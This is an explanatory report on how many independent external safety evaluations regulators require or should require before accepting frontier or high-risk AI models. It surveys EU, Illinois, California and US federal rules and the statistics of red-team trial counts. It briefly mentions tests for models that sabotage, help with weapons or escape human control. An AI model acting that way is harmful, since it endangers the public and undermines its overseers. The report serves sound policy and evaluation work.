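# How Many Independent Safety Evaluations a High-Risk AI Model Should Need Before Regulators Accept It

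## What an independent safety evaluation is and what acceptance means

Developers of the most capable AI models now often let outsiders test the models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Regulators then have to decide how much to rely on those tests. In the simplest case, a developer submits a new model with one report from an outside laboratory that tested for dangerous abilities and found none above the agreed limit. The regulator can allow the model onto the market based on that report, or ask for a second one, which costs money and may delay the release by weeks.

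How many evaluations a regulator should ask for depends on what counts as one, and people in this field use the same few words for different activities. Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that people often treat auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable, and then expect different things from the same exercise.

### Evaluations, audits and their neighbours

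A safety evaluation is a planned test of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, with a stated method and a stated result. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that carries out such a test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's testing body published before February 2025, describes four procedures that fit this definition. In an automated evaluation, staff give the model a long list of questions or tasks, and a second language model grades the answers using a marking scheme written by experts. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a multi-step job, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists interact with the model to find out what harmful help it will give. An uplift study compares people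 who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The quickest automated round takes a few days, while full red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks, so the amount of work in one evaluation varies widely.

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, and it is not enough on its own to judge safety. It becomes part of a safety evaluation once somebody has linked the questions to a way of causing harm and, as Bogen recommends, decided before the test which score would be alarming. The AI Security Institute was still working towards setting thresholds in advance when it wrote, and it warned against making strong claims based on automated testing alone.

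Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, may or may not amount to a safety evaluation. Bogen points out that it serves two aims, finding unforeseen harms and checking particular safeguards. The first requires a varied group of testers who are free to explore, while the second requires specialist knowledge and perhaps a fixed protocol. A regulator can interpret a clean result from a fixed protocol because the testers can report how many attacks of a given kind they tried and how many succeeded. A clean result from free exploration is harder to use, since nobody knows what share of the possible harms the testers covered.

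An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and may include safety evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine a company's information security, its internal use of its own models and how it makes safety decisions, because testing the model alone misses risks that arise in the organisation around it. (By "frontier" they mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.) *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists questions an audit should cover, including where the training data came from, what controls exist for monitoring the system and how good its documentation is. A company could do well on most of that list even if nobody had tested its model for dangerous abilities.

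Buck, a writer on the forum LessWrong who works at the AI safety group Redwood, similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and finds it "pretty weird" that papers on auditing, including Brundage and colleagues', so often conflate the two. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, generates facts when it measures a model's dangerous capabilities, but it analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Both kinds of work are useful, but a regulator that asks for a second evaluation and receives a review of the first gets an expert opinion and no new measurements.

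A developer's own tests may use exactly the same methods as an outsider's. In 2024 NTIA judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones, and developers have the best access to their own systems. But they may test them too leniently. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. A developer's test is evidence, sometimes very good evidence, but it doesn't count as an independent evaluation.

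### One report, one evaluator, one risk

People who agree on what an evaluation is can still easily arrive at different totals, because "one evaluation" may mean one report, one evaluator or one risk tested.

| What the regulator receives | Reports | Evaluators | Risks tested | Tests per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory tests for cyber, biological and autonomy risks and writes a single report | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
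| Three laboratories each test for a different one of those risks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two laboratories both test for cyber risk | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One laboratory tests for cyber risk twice and reports each time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Reports from three laboratories don't check one another if each laboratory tested for something different. If the cyber team missed a dangerous ability, the other two reports would not reveal it. To check the cyber result, a regulator needs a replication, meaning a second evaluation of the same claim.

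Public accounts often don't make clear how many times each hazard was tested. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Knowing that there were two evaluators isn't enough to tell whether any single hazard was tested twice.

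For a regulator, the most useful thing to count is a test of one claim, about one version of a model, by one evaluator. "One risk" is a looser unit because it can cover different tasks and different versions of the model. The AI Security Institute found that performance can vary greatly from one kind of cyber task to another, so a low score in one area is poor evidence that a model is harmless in the rest. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, "model" can cover versions with different tools and with stronger or weaker safeguards. A test on a version without safeguards measures what the model could do for a determined attacker, while a test on the version that customers use also measures whether the safeguards hold. A clean result on the customer version therefore does not replicate a clean result on the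 version without safeguards.

### Two meanings of "independent"

An evaluation can be independent of the developer. The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or body that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. Bogen treats this independence as a matter of degree. At the low end, a company assesses itself, with privileged access to its own systems. Further up, a credible and reasonably disinterested party verifies the company's claims. At the top, an impartial investigator sets the scope of the inquiry and describes the findings without constraint. Where an evaluation falls on this scale depends largely on who pays the evaluator and who grants it access to the model.

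An evaluation can also be independent of another evaluation, in the statistical sense that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Two laboratories with no ties to the developer may use the same question set and the same grading model. If the grading model marks dangerous answers as harmless, both laboratories will report that the evaluated model is safe. Conversely, a developer's team and an outside laboratory may use such different methods that their errors have little in common, although only the laboratory is free of the developer's influence.

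The difference matters when a regulator combines reports. If two tests each miss a dangerous ability one time in five, both will miss it one time in twenty-five when their errors are unrelated, but as often as one time in five when the errors have the same cause.

The Code defines independence only as freedom from the developer. Its quality standards for evaluations come closer to the other sense of independence, some more than others. One standard is reproducibility, which means that other researchers should get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A laboratory that reproduces a test checks that the first team ran it properly and reported it correctly, but it also repeats any fault in the questions or the grading. The Code's examples of sound method include repeating evaluations under different conditions and in different environments, which makes such faults more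 likely to show up. The AI Security Institute similarly argues for having many parties approach the problem from "multiple angles and perspectives".

### "High-risk" in law and in ordinary speech

In ordinary speech, a high-risk model is one that could do serious harm, but the EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for AI systems in particular uses. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways a system can qualify. The first is to be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside assessment of the product before sale. The second is to have a use listed in an annex of sensitive areas, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. A developer can avoid classification under the second by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the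 system profiles people.

The first route narrowed in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

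The most capable general-purpose models belong to a separate category called models with systemic risk. They have "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer). The Commission can also decide to place a model in this category.

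So a simple program that ranks job applicants can be a high-risk system even though it has no dangerous abilities. A model that can plan a cyberattack may be a systemic-risk model without being a high-risk system, although another company could build a high-risk system on top of it. Most people would call both high-risk AI, and both raise the question of how many outside tests are enough.

### The forms that acceptance takes

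Acceptance is a regulator's decision that a model may go on the market or stay there. The regulator can state this decision or make it by not objecting. The strongest form is a licence before release, which bars the developer from selling the model until the regulator has expressly agreed. New medicines reach the market this way.

A conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, and the AI Act uses it for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes an internal route, in which the developer does the assessment, from a third-party route, in which a notified body does it. A notified body is an outside organisation that national authorities have designated to do these assessments. The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* centres on the developer's quality management system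 and the system's technical documentation, so even a third-party assessment resembles an audit more than a safety evaluation.

In a weaker form of acceptance, the developer files a report and carries on unless the regulator objects. This is roughly the position of developers who have signed the Code and make systemic-risk models. They write reports on their models for the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory arm, and keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations in case it asks for them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act, and the Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers.

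Under a periodic audit duty, the law requires a company to commission outside checks, but no official has to approve the product first. New York City's Local Law 144, which Bogen counts among the first concrete rules to require independent audits of algorithms, applies to automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group. If a tool passes 30 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.6.

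Most frontier models fall under these weaker forms or are not required to have outside tests at all. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often undertake external assessments that no law requires. A licensing authority that wants a second evaluation can keep a model off the market until the report arrives, but a regulator that only receives filings may have to ask for one while the model is already on sale, and may have to persuade the developer to commission it.

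### False acceptance and false rejection

Whatever form acceptance takes, the regulator can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is accepting a model that is unsafe by the regulator's own criterion, and a false rejection is refusing or delaying a model that is safe by that criterion. Delay counts as a false rejection because people who would have benefited from a safe model go without that benefit while they wait.

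These decision errors differ from testing errors. Charnock and colleagues call it a false negative when evaluators fail to detect a dangerous capability that exists, and a false positive when they overestimate what a model can do. A false negative leads to a false acceptance if nothing else in the file points to the danger. A false acceptance can also occur when every test worked but nobody tested for the relevant hazard, in which case repeating the existing tests would not have helped.

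Requiring a model to pass a second evaluation as well as the first usually makes the regulator more likely to catch a dangerous model, but also more likely to hold up a harmless one by mistake. Which effect matters more depends on how bad the harm would be and how much the public would lose by waiting.

Both definitions also assume that the regulator has a criterion for accepting a model, which is often doubtful for frontier models. Under the Code, the developer writes the "systemic risk acceptance criteria" into its own safety framework and uses them to decide whether its model's risks are acceptable. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. Without such a criterion, a regulator can learn a lot about a model's capabilities from a second report and still not know whether to accept the model.

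## How many external evaluations current laws and codes require

No major AI law or code requires two outside evaluators to test the same model for the same danger. The most demanding, the EU's Code of Practice, in effect requires one outside evaluation for each serious risk, with two exemptions. The other rules mostly require an audit of the developer or let the developer decide whether to have outside checks. The table shows the rules as of early October 2026.

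| Rule | Outside evaluations required | Who carries them out | When | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (systemic-risk models) | None | The developer tests its own model | Before and after release | The developer must reduce the risk |
| EU Code of Practice (developers that signed it) | In effect one per systemic risk, with two exemptions | Independent external evaluator | Before release | The developer may not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
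| EU AI Act, Article 43 (most listed sensitive uses) | None | The developer assesses its own system | Before sale, from December 2027 | The developer must fix the system before selling it |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 (some biometric systems; regulated products) | One conformity assessment | Usually a notified body | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No certificate, so no sale |
| Illinois SB 315 | One compliance audit a year | Third-party auditor | From January 2028 | Published findings and a possible fine |
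| California SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | None | – | – | – |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None; federal review is voluntary | Federal government | Up to a month before release | Not public |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An external auditor, by voluntary promise | Outside auditor | Not a condition of release | No legal penalty |

### Systemic-risk models in the EU

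Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The article does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A developer that followed only the Act could therefore release a model that no outsider had tested.

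Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promise more. Appendix 3.5 requires them to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own teams. This duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer adds any other systemic risks it identifies.

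The appendix doesn't say how many evaluators each risk needs. Its plural "evaluators" might suggest at least two, but Measure 7.4, which lists what the developer has to send to the AI Office about outside tests, suggests that one is enough. A developer must justify using no external evaluator, but if it used "at least one", it only has to explain why it chose that evaluator, not why it stopped at one. So a single laboratory could satisfy the appendix by testing for all four risks and writing one report.

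The Code's first draft was vaguer and possibly stricter. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, it called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the AI Office among the possible testers. The AI Office could have argued under that wording that one test was insufficient for an unusually dangerous model. The final appendix drops "sufficient" and simply requires the use of external evaluators, without naming the AI Office as one of them.

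The outside tests are part of the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before it places a model on the market. The Code entitles external evaluators to adequate time and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is about four times as long as Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing time may matter as much to a regulator as the number of evaluators, since two rushed tests could both miss an ability that one longer test would have revealed.

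### The two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 lets a developer go without external evaluators in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning roughly that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the developer foresees no materially greater risk from it. This exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model could need external evaluation for cyber risk but not for biological risk.

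The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares the Code's requirements with the practices of eight developers, paraphrases this condition as the model being "already proven comparably safe". That wording makes the exemption sound stricter than it is, because the developer decides whether its own model qualifies. It must justify the decision in its report to the AI Office, but no outsider has to confirm it before release.

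The other exemption covers a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. It has these conditions:

- The developer has failed to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators.
- It started searching early. The Code's example of such an effort is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.
- It promptly notified the evaluators it identified.
- When it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, it takes into account the extra uncertainty that comes from having no outside evaluation.

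The 20-day call is an example, not a minimum, so a developer could argue that a shorter search was enough. The developer also does not have to postpone the release until an evaluator becomes free. It has to be more cautious in its own judgement, but the Code does not specify by how much.

This exemption also limits what a stricter rule could achieve. If few laboratories are qualified to test for a given risk, requiring two of them would lead more developers to report that they could not find enough evaluators. Regulators would have to either expand the supply of evaluators first or narrow the exemption to cover only the second evaluation.

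The reporting rules also have a small gap. Measure 7.4 requires a developer to justify the absence of external evaluators only if none was involved at all. If a developer has an outside laboratory test for cyber risk but finds nobody to test for manipulation, the measure, read literally, doesn't require the developer to justify the missing manipulation test. The AI Office would have to look for the omission, though it could find it because the developer must report all relevant test results and describe how it obtained them.

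### What a bad result leads to under the Code

An external evaluator can't block a release. The developer considers the outside findings together with its own and decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its own safety framework. If it decides they aren't, Measure 4.2 forbids it to proceed and requires it to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

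That further round may include another outside test, but the developer will usually have changed the model or its safeguards by then. The new test then shows whether the changes worked, but it doesn't check the first evaluator's findings as a replication would.

If an evaluator reports a danger and the developer disagrees, the developer may still go ahead. Its report to the AI Office must say whether and how the outside input affected its decision, and must include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The developer's report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, however, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the developer first sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The interim version doesn't have to include the evaluators'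 reports, so the AI Office may not see an outside evaluator's warning until three weeks after customers have started using the model.

### The objection that internal testing is enough

Industry critics of Appendix 3.5 object that the Code demands external testing even though the Act lets developers rely on internal testing alone. They are right about the Act, since Article 55 does not require developers to use external evaluators and recital 114 presents internal and external testing as alternatives.

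Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a developer can show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then assesses those means. The Code's preamble also encourages recognition for developers that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Recital 114 calls for internal or external testing "as appropriate", so someone has to decide when external testing is appropriate, and Appendix 3.5 provides one way to do so.

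This reply seems good enough as long as the Commission is willing to accept other means of showing compliance. If it treated every developer without outside tests as non-compliant, the Code would be compulsory in practice and the objection would be much stronger. For now, the binding minimum for systemic-risk models in the EU is zero outside evaluations, and the figure of one per risk comes from a promise by the companies that signed the Code.

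### High-risk systems under Article 43

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. In seven of the eight areas in the Act's annex of sensitive uses, developers assess their own systems without an outside body. These seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A program that ranks job applicants therefore needs no outside evaluation under the Act, even if employers use it to screen millions of people.

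The eighth area is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people remotely from their faces. The developer may assess the system itself instead of going to a notified body, but only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (which the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If no such standards exist, or the developer has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

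AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the product's existing procedure. The assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure, so the developer needs only one assessment. If a notified body finds that a system doesn't comply, it refuses the certificate and the developer can't lawfully sell the system. An outside test under the Code has much weaker consequences. But a notified body may issue a certificate without running its own test.

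None of these assessments is required yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### State laws in the United States

Illinois is the only American state that requires outsiders to check the developers of frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in California or New York. The Illinois House of Representatives voted 110 to 0 for the bill, SB 315 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

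The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's safety provisions. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

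The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls, but doesn't have to test a model. The law requires one audit per company per year, so a company that releases five models in 2028 still needs only one audit. The company can also release a model without waiting for the audit. If it receives its audit report every January, a model it launches in February may be in use for eleven months before the next report.

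A bad audit has no automatic consequence for the model. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The attorney general can then sue, for instance if the company broke its own safety framework. The maximum penalty, which also applies to skipping the audit, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the publicity may deter it more.

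The Illinois law also has two provisions on outside testing, but neither sets a minimum number of evaluations. A large developer's published framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer could meet the second requirement by truthfully reporting that none did, but the disclosures would at least let the public compare companies.

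Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows two earlier ones, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, but adds an audit requirement. Advocates had wanted audit clauses in the earlier laws too, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but the final versions left them out. California and New York therefore require no outside evaluations. MultiState also notes that the 2028 start date gives the field roughly a year and a half to develop the auditing expertise the Illinois law needs.

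California passed two further laws in September 2026, which require less than they may seem to. SB 813 creates a category of state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive describes the laws as a framework for independent third-party evaluation and audits of AI models. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law a landmark that establishes independent evaluations, but also describes the framework as voluntary.

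The new chapter in the final version of SB 813 does not require a developer to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating these organisations. An audit carried out to a recognised standard may help a developer that is sued over harm caused by its model, because the audit counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

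AB 1405 appears to work in a similar way. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version defined a "covered audit" as one that some other state law requires. A registry built on this definition regulates auditors but leaves the audit requirements to other laws. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". She may be right, but a legislature would still have to pass the requirement.

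### Voluntary federal arrangements

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that sets up a review of the most advanced models for national security risks. The government may examine a model for up to a month before its public release, and developers choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). A government laboratory counts as an external evaluator, so a model that goes through the review could receive at least one external evaluation.

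It is hard to tell what that evaluation consists of. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework behind the order and objected to a confidential process. Without the framework, outsiders can't know how many tests the government runs on each risk or what happens if a model does badly. A foreign regulator that wanted to rely on the review would have the same problem.

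The White House followed this with an accord on September 29, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Like the Illinois law, it has an outsider check the company rather than promising a set number of outside tests for each model.

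### Whether any rule requires replication

A few provisions come close to requiring a second evaluation of the same claim. Annex VII of the AI Act, which governs assessments by notified bodies, is perhaps the closest. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. This can produce a second measurement, but only one of the two comes from outside the developer. It also happens only when something in the file has already raised doubts, so a mistaken but convincing test wouldn't trigger it.

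The Commission has a similar power over systemic-risk models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It could use this power to repeat an outside test that it distrusted. The Commission decides whether to do so, and developers don't have to obtain a second evaluation in advance.

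The European Commission's Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. A developer can show this by, for example, having independent third parties reproduce the evaluations, having them peer reviewed, or giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. A developer can therefore meet the standard by making replication possible, even if nobody attempts it.

Measure 3.5 of the Code, which applies after release, is more demanding than Appendix 3.5 about the number of evaluators. It requires the developer to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model on the market and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If several laboratories take part,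 two of them may well test for the same risk. But the Code doesn't define "adequate" or call for anyone to coordinate the work, so five evaluators could all examine cyber risk while nobody examined manipulation. Their results also come too late to inform the decision to release.

Other provisions limit duplication. Under the Code, developers need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. California's SB 813 directs the state to minimise duplicative obligations, where practicable, by accepting reports that auditors prepared for similar requirements. Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's own if the federal law requires substantially equivalent audits. This is sensible for compliance audits, because a second auditor who checks the same documents against nearly the same standard will rarely learn much. But a second test for a dangerous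 ability can reveal something the first missed, so a legislature that wanted replication would have to exempt such tests from its rules against duplication.

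## What one adequately powered evaluation can show

A larger or better first evaluation can sometimes make a second one unnecessary. How much a regulator gains from a second evaluation therefore depends on the statistical power of the first, which is the probability that it detects a hazard of a given size if the hazard exists.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent, and an outside laboratory wants to know how often the refusals fail. Each request is one trial, and a harmful answer counts as a failure. The table gives the chance that the laboratory sees at least one failure.

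| True failure rate | 100 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% |

A test of 300 requests will almost certainly expose a safeguard that fails once in 100 requests but miss one that fails once in 10,000. So we can judge a test's power only after specifying the failure rate that worries the regulator.

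### The reversed burden

In most experiments, researchers start from the hypothesis that there is no effect and need strong evidence to reject it. A drug company that runs too small a trial mainly hurts itself, because it will probably fail to show that its drug works.

If a regulator started from the hypothesis that a model is safe and looked for evidence of danger, a small test would help the developer. A laboratory that tries 20 requests will almost never find a rare failure, and the developer could then report that outside testers found nothing wrong.

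The regulator should therefore start from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, for instance that its refusals fail on at least 1% of requests, and reject that hypothesis only if such a model would be very unlikely to produce the test results. Twenty trials without a failure are not enough, since a model with a 1% failure rate would produce that result 82% of the time.

### What a clean result rules out

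The number of trials needed follows from a short calculation. If the model fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test:

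*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, so 300 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula, which medical statisticians described in 1983, to AI safety tests. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes 299,572 clean trials, but the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has only 2,100 questions.

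The 95% confidence attached to these bounds means that a model with a failure rate at the bound would have produced a clean test only 5% of the time. It does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe.

A bound of 1% may also be too high if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The rate a regulator needs to exclude therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker could make before somebody noticed.

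The formula also shows when several small evaluations are as good as one large one. A single clean test of 100 trials excludes failure rates above about 3%. If three laboratories each run 100 clean trials, drawing different requests from the same range of tasks and using the same methods on the same version of the model, the chance of all three results is (1 − *p*)^100 cubed, or (1 − *p*)^300. The regulator learns exactly as much as it would from one laboratory running 300 clean trials. Separate laboratories may still be worth having because they are less likely to make the same mistakes, but splitting the trials between them adds no statistical power.

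A regulator that insists on zero failures will also reject many safe models. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, a model with a true rate of only 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials, so about a quarter of such models would be wrongly rejected. If the laboratory runs 473 trials and the regulator tolerates one failure, a model at the 1% limit still passes only 5% of the time, but false rejections of the safer model fall to about 8%.

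Allowing a failure makes sense for a safeguard, where the regulator cares about the failure rate, but less sense when the regulator wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. As Kaur points out, one harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce it, while failing to find one is little evidence that better testers would also fail.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes many more trials than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculated how likely the eight suites would be to detect that a new model's failure rate had fallen from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect the improvement only 23% of the time, and a laboratory would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to detect it 80% of the time. Yet a run on AdvBench with no failures excludes any failure rate above 0.57%, so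 the test can show that a new model fails less than once in 100 of these requests even when it is too weak to support the developer's claim that the model is twice as safe as the old one.

### When 300 prompts count as 55

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Real test prompts rarely meet this condition. Evaluators often write a few dozen templates and produce several variations of each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others.

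Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With 300 prompts, 10 from each of 30 templates, and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 prompts then count as about 55 independent ones (300 ÷ 5.5), and a clean result excludes failure rates above about 5% instead of 1%.

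Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ from template to template. For the same 300 prompts, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%. If the ten variations of a template always produced the same result, the laboratory would have only 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5%. The laboratory can't claim a bound of 1%, and to know which of the higher bounds it can claim, it has to estimate the correlation from its own data.

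Asking the same question many times has a similar limit. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had already proposed treating test questions as a sample from a larger unseen set. Regulators nearly always care about the larger set, because attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

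Evaluators therefore have to state what they counted as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), for example, reports a test of how often an evaluation method raises false alarms. The method raised none in 20 components, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each operating condition turns the same data into 54 cases with no false alarms and lowers the limit to 5.4%.

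Kaur found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can estimate what share of prompts sometimes produce a bad answer, but not how often users would get one.

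Expert red-teaming is the extreme case. By Kaur's count, a specialist who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with another specialist or at least no information carried over from the first. A report of 10,000 expert attempts may therefore describe only a few independent trials.

### A trial that was too small to settle its question

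Evaluators can plan a test's size carefully and still get it wrong, because the calculation depends on a guess about how often people or models will succeed. This happened in the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no protocols, and worked on five tasks that together model how someone could build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

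The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the people with language models (5.2%) and five of those with only the internet (6.6%) did so. The success rate with language models was therefore 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

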